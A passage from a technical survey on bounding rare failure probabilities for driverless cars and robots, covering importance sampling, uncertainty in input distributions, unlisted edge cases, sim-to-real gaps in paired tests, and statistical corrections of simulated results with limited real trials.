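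Deep IS gave much closer estimates, but it assumes that the first batch of data represents all the important failures. If that batch contains no examples of mode B, Deep IS can miss it, just as the cross-entropy method can. In this experiment, the search for dominating points took 72 hours and stopped after finding 100, although there were far more. The estimates still agreed with plain sampling, so the omitted points probably mattered little here.

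### Guarantees for a fixed number of runs

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) obtain an upper bound without assuming anything about the shape of the failure set. They draw a fraction α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the base distribution. Every scenario is then at least 1 − α times as common as in ordinary operation, so no run can have a weight above W = 1/(1 − α). If half the runs come from each source, the largest possible weight is 2, whereas a run ending in mode B had a weight of 100.

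With the weights limited, a known inequality for averages of bounded quantities gives a bound that holds for any number of runs N. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the runs happened to miss. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/N.

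In the example with two modes, 10,000 runs with half from the base distribution would still miss B 61% of the time. But the bound would then be about 0.0017, which is above the true value, although 16 times too high. Plain sampling with no failures would have given a bound of 0.0003. Showing that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ would take at least 17 billion runs with the new bound, compared with 3 billion failure-free runs with plain sampling. Some extra runs are unavoidable without assumptions about where failures lie, because only the runs from the base distribution test the regions that the engineer overlooked.

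The method is more useful when failures are common enough to observe. Dietrich and colleagues tested a set of starting positions and speeds that was supposed to be safe for a car following another if it could brake at 8 m/s². In the test it braked at only 3 m/s², and 0.845% of the starts led to a collision. The gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, the method gave a bound of 0.0138 after a million runs, while plain sampling gave 0.0143. The region where the researchers expected failures missed some of them, but the runs from the base distribution covered the rest.

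### Errors in the base distribution

All these bounds apply to the failure probability under the assumed base distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution can be estimated.

A small error in the assumed distribution of gusts can have a large effect on the estimate. The drone that crashes in gusts above 4 has a crash probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the standard deviation of the gusts is 1. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.4 times as high. The same error matters more for rarer events. For a drone that crashes only in gusts above 6, the true probability would be 25 times the calculated one.

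If the gusts really follow a normal distribution, ordinary weather records can solve this problem. About 5,000 independent measurements determine the standard deviation to within 1%, and so the crash probability to within about 17%. The greater difficulty is that the records may fit a normal curve everywhere except in the tail. Navigation blunders caused the same difficulty over the North Atlantic. Suppose one gust in 1,000 comes from a storm in which the standard deviation is 3. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.4%, but crashes become almost four times as likely. A record of 1,000 gusts would contain about one storm gust, usually of unremarkable strength, and would have only a 12% chance of including any gust above 4.

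Simulating directly from the recorded values avoids assuming a normal curve, but then no simulated gust can be stronger than the strongest on record. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied when this matters for failures that depend on a sum of many independent quantities. For example, the drone crashes when the strengths of 16 gusts add up to more than 16. With normal gusts, it usually crashes because many of them are moderately strong, and even a short record contains plenty of those. If the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, the usual cause is one enormous gust, and a simulation that can't produce that gust misses almost all of the crash probability.

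They also tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded data and measuring how much the estimate changes. In heavy-tailed cases it greatly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of observations was close to 1/p. Fitting a separate curve to the largest values helped somewhat but introduced its own errors. A statistic that measures how heavy the tail is did identify the cases where the bootstrap was unreliable, so an engineer could at least use it to decide when to collect more data.

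### Worst cases over nearby distributions

An engineer who doesn't trust the base distribution can calculate the highest failure probability among all distributions close to it. That probability depends heavily on how closeness is measured. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square change that turns draws from one distribution into draws from the other. For example, if making every gust 10% stronger raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, the distance between the two distributions is 0.1.

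The worst distribution within that distance gives a much higher crash probability than the one with a standard deviation of 1.1. It leaves most gusts unchanged and strengthens every gust between 2.48 and 4 just enough to cause a crash. About one gust in 150 exceeds 2.48, so the worst-case crash probability is 0.0066.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the corresponding calculation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the cross-entropy method uses. The limits in the last two rows of the table are just wide enough to include a standard deviation of 1.1.

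| Assumption about the gusts | Crash probability | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| One in 1,000 from a storm | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| Worst case, Kullback–Leibler | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 88 |
| Worst case, Wasserstein | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 210 |

Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a fixed Wasserstein distance δ and a distant failure threshold r, the worst-case probability shrinks no faster than δ²/r², because moving a fraction δ²/r² of ordinary scenarios to the threshold uses up the permitted distance. With a threshold of 6 and δ = 0.1, the worst case is at least 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, although the original probability is 10⁻⁹. Keeping the worst case below twice the original would require δ to be less than 0.0002. Measuring even the average strength of gusts that accurately would take about 28 million recorded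 gusts.

The Kullback–Leibler version is less pessimistic here, but it excludes any scenario with zero probability under the base distribution. If the simulator never produces a fallen power line, no distribution in the permitted range will contain one. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, use a related family of measures that lets the analyst specify which changes to the tail are plausible. This can tighten the bound, but the analyst then needs other evidence about the tail.

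### Situations nobody has listed

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that unknown situations may dominate the risk of driverless cars. According to *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, each situation is so unlikely that it probably isn't in the training data, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that developers may not be able to make a car safe enough by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing each one.

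Suppose one car has ten dangerous weaknesses, each showing up once in 10,000 miles on average, and another has a million, each showing up once in a billion miles. In both cars, some weakness shows up about once in 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, the first car's developer has seen every weakness about 100 times and can fix them all. The second car's developer has seen about 1,000 different weaknesses, nearly all of them once, and fixing them removes only 0.1% of the risk.

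These two cases produce different test logs, so the argument is partly testable. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next observation being a new type can be estimated by the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If almost every surprise in a test log is the first of its kind, many new kinds are probably still to come, but if the same few keep recurring, most of the risk is already known. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide surprises into types, and two people could classify the same log differently.

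Simulation results are weaker evidence on this point. OpenPilot's simulated failures fell into only four groups, but this doesn't show that it has few weaknesses, because the simulator varied only the weather and the behaviour of five vehicles. It couldn't have produced a mattress in the road, for example. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, claims that its search tools find hazardous scenarios that its engineers hadn't encountered, which they can then measure and address. However, a search can only find new combinations of things that the simulator includes.

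A more serious objection to Koopman's argument is that an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. A car that slows down for any object it can't identify may cope with thousands of objects its designers never considered. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) reply in effect that current safety standards focus on specific hazards engineers have identified and rely on assumptions about human supervision. Without a driver, the car has to handle any other hazards by itself.

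The disagreement therefore depends on how often unlisted situations occur and how often they cause harm. If one occurs every 1,000 miles and one in 100,000 of them is fatal, they cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, which is about the overall rate for human drivers. A test fleet can measure how often these situations occur in a few tens of thousands of miles, but directly measuring how often they are fatal would take hundreds of millions.

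## Comparing the same tests in simulation and in reality

A simulator can generate every scenario with the right frequency and still compute the wrong outcome for some of them. Engineers can check for this with paired tests, running the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality. With enough paired tests, they can estimate the discrepancy rate, which is the probability that the system fails in reality in a scenario that it passes in simulation. If a car fails one simulated run in a million but has a discrepancy rate of one in 1,000, its real failure probability is about one in 1,000, and running more simulations doesn't change that.

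### Motion, sensing and computing delay

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) divides the causes of the gap into physical, "cyber" and execution layers. All these causes are easier to see in racing, because a race car drives so close to the limit of its tyres' grip that small errors can make it lose control.

The physical layer covers how the vehicle moves. Simulators often assume constant friction and simple tyres, but real grip changes with the road surface, the temperature and the weight on each wheel. Contact is hard to model because forces can change abruptly; for example, a tyre that grips the road at one speed may slide at a slightly higher one.

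The cyber layer consists of the car's sensor data and its estimate of its own position. Simulated sensors often deliver clean data at exact times, while real camera images blur, lidar returns are sparse, and readings from different sensors arrive at different moments. At 50 metres per second, a position estimate that is 40 milliseconds old is two metres behind the car.

The execution layer covers the time the car's computer takes. Suppose the computer issues 20 steering commands a second and usually needs 20 milliseconds for each, but needs 200 milliseconds for one command in 1,000. The average rises only to 20.2 milliseconds, but a 200-millisecond delay occurs about every 50 seconds, and a car moving at 50 metres per second travels 10 metres during it. Maghsoumi and Fallah therefore want developers to publish the whole distribution of delays.

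These errors can reverse the ranking of two policies, which Maghsoumi and Fallah call a performance flip. Suppose policy A takes corners using 98% of the grip available in the simulator, and policy B uses 90%. A is faster in simulation, but if the real track has 5% less grip, A slides off and B finishes. Training makes flips more likely because it rewards any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if that behaviour relies on the simulator's errors. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe the flip as a recurring problem in racing, but their paper presents a framework with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often the flip happens.

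### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario with different start times, walking distances and pauses. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

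The track tests used seven versions of the scenario, with a motorised platform pulling a dummy across the road. In simulation, two versions were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were safe and surrounded only by safe ones. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and calibrating the car, and the 23 runs took about another half day.

Of the eight track runs of the two versions that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of the five versions that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

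The simulator was clearly useful for choosing dangerous tests, but one failure in 15 runs is a very rough estimate of the discrepancy rate. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 28%. The rate over ordinary scenarios could also be much lower, because the researchers picked three of the five safe versions for being close to unsafe ones, where disagreement is most likely.

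Some of the disagreement probably came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes: the simulated lidar data was sparser than the real data, the simulator's physics was incomplete, and Apollo ran on different computers in simulation and in the car.

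To reduce the effect of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated several track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. For the four runs with accurate position records, the real and simulated paths still differed by about a metre on average. At the worst moment they differed by 5 to 11, on a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. If real paths always stayed within a metre of simulated ones, a simulated run with two metres to spare would guarantee a safe real run. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough for such guarantees.

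Real runs also differed from each other. In four track runs of one unsafe version, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. Because outcomes vary, even a perfect simulator will produce a different outcome from the real run in some paired tests. If a scenario fails half the time in both simulation and reality, and the runs are independent, the outcomes will differ in about half the pairs. Repeating each test in both settings and comparing the failure rates separates this randomness from the simulator's errors.

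### A verified controller in a real corridor

A paired test can also check a proof. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car by lidar alone around a right-angle bend between two corridors. Their model combined the car's equations of motion with a formula for the distance to the walls that each lidar ray should measure. They set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

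They attempted this for 12 networks that each read 21 lidar rays, although a full scan has 1,081. The verification program completed the proof for seven networks, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one.

The researchers then used all 12 networks to drive a car in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten times each, at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The real corridor had reflective surfaces, which the model did not include. A lidar ray that hits one can bounce away, so the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. The car crashed in 11 of 120 runs with most of these surfaces covered, and in 44 of 120 with them uncovered.

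In the covered corridor, the seven verified networks crashed almost as often (6 of 70 runs, or 9%) as the five unverified ones (5 of 50, or 10%), although Ivanov and colleagues interpret this corridor as a case in which verification is associated with safe behaviour. In the uncovered corridor, the rates were 33% for the verified networks and 42% for the others, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs. These crashes don't contradict the proofs, which assume that the lidar measures every distance correctly. In terms of the earlier bound, most of the risk was in P(not A), the probability that an assumption is false.

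The training method made a much larger difference. In the uncovered corridor, the six networks trained with one algorithm crashed 38 times in 60 runs, and the six trained with another crashed six times.

Ivanov and colleagues later made five lidar rays near the bend fail in simulation. Four of the networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs each. The corrected simulation ranked the networks in nearly the right order, but the researchers knew which fault to add only because they had seen the real car crash.

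### Which part of the simulator is wrong

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated errors in sensing from errors in motion by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. They tested two driving systems with a small car on indoor tracks. One was a neural network, trained on recordings from the real car, that steered from camera images. The other found obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and planned a path around them.

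The car was tested in ordinary simulation, in real driving, and in two intermediate setups. In one, the real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Test | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
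|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

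Simulation was too pessimistic in one test and too optimistic in two. No test produced failures in both simulation and reality, but the totals over all six tests were close, with 5 failures in 29 runs in simulation and 7 in reality. A developer who compared only the totals would think the simulator was fairly accurate.

The simulated car also turned left too sharply, with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But using the real car with simulated sensor data did little to correct the results. The second system's failures came from sensing. When the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer had to detect them, it completed all eight runs at the bend in both simulation and reality, and the distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

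This small car travelled at well below one metre per second in the motion tests, so the balance could differ for a race car at the limit of its tyres' grip. Mixed reality matched the real results best, but it still needs the real car and room, so it can't be run a million times overnight.

### What it means for a camera image to be realistic

A simulated image can look real to a person and still differ in thousands of pixels from what a real camera would record. The driving system may ignore most of those differences and choose the same action, or it may react strongly to one that no person would notice. Even if it usually chooses the same action, its failure rate may be different in simulation than in reality, because failures depend on unusual moments.

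*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement in each of these ways on a residential street in Munich. Researchers drove a car along 450 metres of the street at 20 km/h while a neural network steered using camera images. They rebuilt the street with Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, soft-edged blobs of colour to the recorded photographs so that a computer can draw the scene from other positions. For comparison, they also rebuilt it with the ordinary graphics of the CARLA simulator.

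Splatting reduced the difference between the simulated and real images by 85%, as measured by a standard statistic for comparing sets of images. But the published error figures imply that individual pixels were still typically wrong by about 15% of the full brightness range, compared with 27% for CARLA's own graphics.

The network completed all three real runs and all three runs with splatting. With CARLA's graphics it failed every time, about a fifth of the way along the street. But in the splatting runs the car was outside the expected driving corridor 67% of the time, and while outside it was off by half a metre on average. The only other vehicles in the rebuilt scene were parked cars, and half a metre could matter on a street with oncoming traffic. Even with no failures in three runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%.

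Other researchers compare actions image by image. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gave the same planning network real and rebuilt images of the same drives. The planned path missed the reference path by an average of 0.76 metres with real images and 0.82 with rebuilt ones, compared with 0.94 to 1.15 for three other simulators. Similar average errors don't show that the plans were alike, because two plans can miss by the same distance on opposite sides. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares the plans directly. Replacing real images with simulated versions moved the planned position four seconds ahead by a median of 0.15 metres and left the decision to go or stop unchanged in 99.0% of images.

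That is close agreement, but a median doesn't describe the worst cases, and the 1% of images with a different decision could include the dangerous ones. These comparisons are also open-loop, meaning the plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan, which changes the next image, so a small difference can grow. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), earlier research found that driving models with similar open-loop errors completed from 20% to 100% of complex urban tests in closed loop.

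Closed-loop driving also takes the car off the recorded path. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that the rebuilt scene then has to supply views that no camera recorded. A car that swerves to avoid a collision may need these views, so the images may be least reliable in the runs that determine the failure probability. *Instant NuRec* (2026) found that two ways of rebuilding scenes ranked five policy configurations identically over 140 closed-loop scenes, but both methods produced simulations and could share the same errors.

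### Worlds generated by a neural network

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recorded video to predict the next camera images from the recent ones and the car's actions. It can generate situations that never happened, and there are no recordings to check those against.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that such a model needs its own validation before anyone uses its results as safety evidence. They propose five levels:

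- The video looks plausible and stays coherent over time.
- Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures.
- The model's reactions match real measurements within a declared range of conditions and length of run, and it refuses tests outside that range.
- Engineers can tell whether the policy or the world model caused a failure.
- Results in the model correlate with results in reality.

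Of two driving models tested on parts of the first three levels, the one with the better video followed the commanded actions less well. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that good video doesn't guarantee correct reactions. There is also reason to expect errors when a policy under test does something human drivers rarely do, such as swerving suddenly at high speed. The training recordings contain only actions that human drivers chose, so the model has little data from which to predict what happens next.

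Even the highest level, correlation with reality, doesn't guarantee the right failure rate. If a world model produced exactly a tenth of the real failures for every policy, the correlation would be perfect and every failure rate would be ten times too low. *PrimeSim* (2026) found a less extreme case by running eight robot policies from the same 300 starting states in a standard simulator and in two world models. One world model had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator, but it gave the best policy a success rate of 66.7%, compared with 85.0% in the simulator, which more than doubled the failure rate from 15% to 33%. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight policies correctly and was never more than 7 percentage points off. Both world models were compared with a simulator, so these errors don't include the gap between that simulator and a real robot.

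Comparisons with real vehicles are scarcer. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy in the company's world model and on real vehicles. The rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the approximate 95% interval for the late-braking correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.98 in magnitude. These are the developer's own results, and although matching rankings can help it choose between versions, they don't show how often any version fails. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions that internal road testers noticed improvements after a policy was trained in a world model, but gives no measurements from the road.

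### Bounding the error of the next state

Comparing complete runs doesn't show how large the model's error is at each step. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a bound on that error, which can vary with the state and the command. Let x be the state of a robot, such as its position and heading, and u the command it receives. Simple equations predict the next state f(x, u). A more detailed simulator gives f̂(x, u, w), where w is random noise. The simulation-gap function γ is a limit on the difference between the equations and the simulator's average:

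|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

with a separate limit for each part of the state. The researchers find it from paired data:

1. They choose test states so that every possible state is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. At each test state and for each command, they calculate the next state from the equations once and run the simulator 1,000 times, then compare the average with the equations.
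3. They fit a simple function that is at least as large as every difference they found, with a margin for sampling error.
4. They add Lε, plus a second margin for sampling error, to cover the states they didn't test.

L comes from assuming Lipschitz continuity, which means that moving the starting state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. L is the sum of these multiples for the equations, the simulator's average and the fitted function. If L is 0.1 and every state is within 2 centimetres of a tested one, the allowance is 2 millimetres.

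Contact can break this assumption. A robot that just misses a table leg keeps moving, while one that starts a millimetre to the side may hit it and stop. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the multiples from data, so they could overlook such a sudden change between two test states.

Once γ is known, an engineer can design a controller that stays safe for every next state within γ of the prediction. Sangeerth and colleagues did this for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a simulator with obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

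The bound was loose. It allowed a position error of about 11 centimetres in each 0.01-second step, during which the robot could travel only 1 centimetre. It also applies to the average of many runs, so an individual run could still end in a collision.

The stated confidence of 95.95% is doubtful as well, because putting the paper's variance limits into its own formula gives about 57%. The proof also controls the sampling error for only one state and command at a time. Covering all of them at once would require a stricter calculation.

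The larger limitation is that γ measures only the gap between the equations and a simulator, not the gap between the simulator and reality. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real machines for later work. Repeating the procedure with a real robot would mean placing it in every test state and trying each command 1,000 times. Correcting a simulated failure rate takes far less real testing, because it needs only a small number of complete trials.

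## Correcting simulated results with a small number of real trials

Suppose a robot arm fails to pick up an object in 10% of 10,000 simulated attempts. Engineers then run 100 more attempts, each both in reality and in simulation, and the arm fails 18 times in reality and 12 times in simulation. The real failure rate in these paired tests is 6 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Adding this difference to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

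The real tests alone would have given 18%. The corrected figure is lower because the 100 tasks happened to be harder than usual. In simulation, the arm failed 12% of them, compared with 10% overall. If all 12 simulated failures were among the 18 real ones, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, versus 3.8 for the real tests alone. A simulator that is wrong on average can still be useful, as long as the simulated arm tends to fail on the same tasks as the real one.

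### Control variates

A control variate is a cheap measurement that statisticians use to reduce the random error in an expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the idea to robots and to driverless cars at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Let Yᵢ be the real result of paired test i and Gᵢ its simulated result. With n pairs and N further simulated runs with results G′ⱼ, the estimate of the real average is

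μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/N) Σ βG′ⱼ.

The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets. With β = 1, this is the calculation for the robot arm, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best value is N/(N + n) times the covariance of Y and G, divided by the variance of G. The variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)] × Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the simulator gets no weight and the estimate is as good as one from the real tests alone. If ρ is 0.9 and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance falls by 81%.

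The method assumes that every scenario, paired or unpaired, is drawn independently from the conditions in which the system will operate. Luo and colleagues point out that real test data often breaks this assumption, because engineers prefer to collect interesting or dangerous cases.

The paper's largest gain came from 138 real drives through intersections. A simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes reran each drive with the same driving policy, and the estimate also used 781 simulated runs without a real counterpart. The quantity measured was the car's closest distance to another vehicle. The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction cut the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Real tests alone would have needed 807 drives to match that precision. This is close to the method's limit, since even with a perfect simulator the estimate would only have been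 as precise as one from 919 real drives, the total number of pairs and additional simulated runs.

The correlation may have been so high partly because the simulator started from a recording of the same drive. The result is also for average distance, which is a poor indicator of collision risk. A car that always stays 10 metres from other vehicles can have the same average as one that usually stays slightly further away but occasionally hits something.

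The same method barely helped on a four-legged robot. In 200 paired tests of how accurately the robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so the variance fell by just 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculated that 145 pairs could now replace 200 real tests. But training the model had used another 50 pairs, so the net saving was only five real tests.

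### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction, usually with β fixed at 1. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people can label a few images reliably and a computer can label many less reliably. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it to test robot arms and called their method SureSim. The simulator takes the place of the computer's labels, and real trials take the place of the human ones. With simulated scores Gᵢ for all n + N tasks and real scores for n of them chosen at random, the estimate is

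μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − Gᵢ) + [1/(n + N)] Σ Gᵢ.

The first average, which covers only the pairs, is called the rectifier. When simulated runs are plentiful, the correction helps only if the differences Y − G vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have equal variances, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

SureSim's main advantage over Sim2Val is that its confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, provided every score lies between 0 and 1 and the tasks are drawn independently from the intended range. Sim2Val estimates the variance from the data, and a small sample can make that estimate too low. When Badithela and colleagues compared the methods using one simulator as "reality" and another as the simulation, the share of Sim2Val intervals that contained the true average could fall as they added simulated runs.

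Their real experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy, trained only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, was tested on the other objects. Each object received a score between 0 and 1, averaged over five starting positions. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that reaching this width with simulation took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without.

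SureSim was also tested on π₀, a general-purpose robot policy further trained on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20% of the real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same. The simulator reproduced the difficulty of the hardest position but not the smaller differences among the other three. More simulated runs did not help, because the uncertainty came from the rectifier and depended on the number of real trials.

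The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to resemble the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching computer models, so they took the extra objects from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the remaining objects were still easier to grasp on average than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the paired tests would not reveal the error.

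A later paper, *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reported a much larger gain, but its data don't support it well. It tested the grasping policy π₀.₅ in three sets of 20 paired trials. Success rates estimated from the real trials alone ranged from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, which the correction reduced to 2.6. Of the 60 pairs, 29 succeeded in both reality and simulation, 12 failed in both, 12 succeeded only in reality and 7 succeeded only in simulation, which gives a correlation of about 0.3. If the paper used the formula with β = 1, a corrected estimate from 20 pairs should have a standard error of about 12 points, slightly more than an estimate from the real trials alone. With only three sets, the close agreement between the corrected estimates could be luck.

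### Betting on the next real trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get. Before each trial, a group of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and the algorithm places an imaginary bet on the prediction. The size of the bet is

b = λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1,

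where m and v are the mean and variance that the simulators predict, τ is the current estimate, and λ is a caution factor between 0 and 1. This follows the Kelly rule from gambling theory, under which a bet grows with its expected advantage and shrinks with the uncertainty. The new estimate is the average of all the real results so far, weighted by their bets. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets.

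Mahboob and colleagues show that this estimate has a smaller expected squared error than an ordinary average if the reduction in variance exceeds the squared bias. The bias can be serious because the bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, and further trials then barely change the estimate. This helps if the prediction is close to the truth, but if the prediction is wrong, the estimate can settle near the wrong value.

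The algorithm's imaginary winnings are a partial check on whether the simulators help predict real results. If the simulators had no predictive advantage, a starting stake of 1 would have at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more. Large winnings are therefore evidence of an advantage, but they don't give the probability that the weighted estimate is better than an ordinary average.

In one experiment, a robot arm moved a bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. No simulator existed for the task, so the researchers used groups of artificial probability distributions to predict the placement error. Most groups gave better estimates than the ordinary average after enough trials, but a deliberately biased group did not. The comparisons came from 90 overlapping sequences of 30 trials, taken from a single set of 119, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

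Mahboob and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of SureSim on a simulated walking robot. With 50 simulated samples, SureSim was less accurate than an ordinary average. With about 3,200 additional simulated samples, it performed about as well as the betting method.

### Why the correction doesn't work for rare failures

All these experiments measured averages that 20 to 200 real trials can estimate roughly on their own. But a driverless car that fails once in a million scenarios would almost certainly pass all of 1,000 paired tests, in both simulation and reality. Every difference Y − G would then be zero, so the correction and its estimated standard error would also be zero. Betting would do no better, since any weighted average of 1,000 results without a failure is zero.

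A much more dangerous car could easily produce the same result. If it failed in one in 1,000 real scenarios and the simulator missed every failure, 1,000 paired tests would still have a 37% chance of showing no disagreement. Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring tail metrics, which describe rare and extreme outcomes, is critical but outside their focus. They also list their focus on averages as a limitation.

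To see what paired tests can show about rare failures, let S mean that the system fails in simulation and R that it fails in reality. A real failure happens either in a scenario that also fails in simulation or in one that passes there, so

P(R) = P(R and S) + P(R and not S) ≤ P(S) + δ,

where δ = P(R and not S) is the discrepancy rate. Enough simulated runs can measure P(S) as accurately as we like, but only paired tests provide direct evidence about δ. If n randomly chosen pairs contain no discrepancy, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n for δ. The table adds this to two simulated failure probabilities.

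| Pairs without a discrepancy | Bound if P(S) = 10⁻³ | Bound if P(S) = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100,000 | 1.03 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 million | 1.001 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 1,000 pairs, the bound can't go below 0.3%, however small the simulated failure probability is. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million pairs. In the pedestrian experiment at GoMentum Station, 23 track runs took half a day. At that pace, 3 million runs would take about 180 years.

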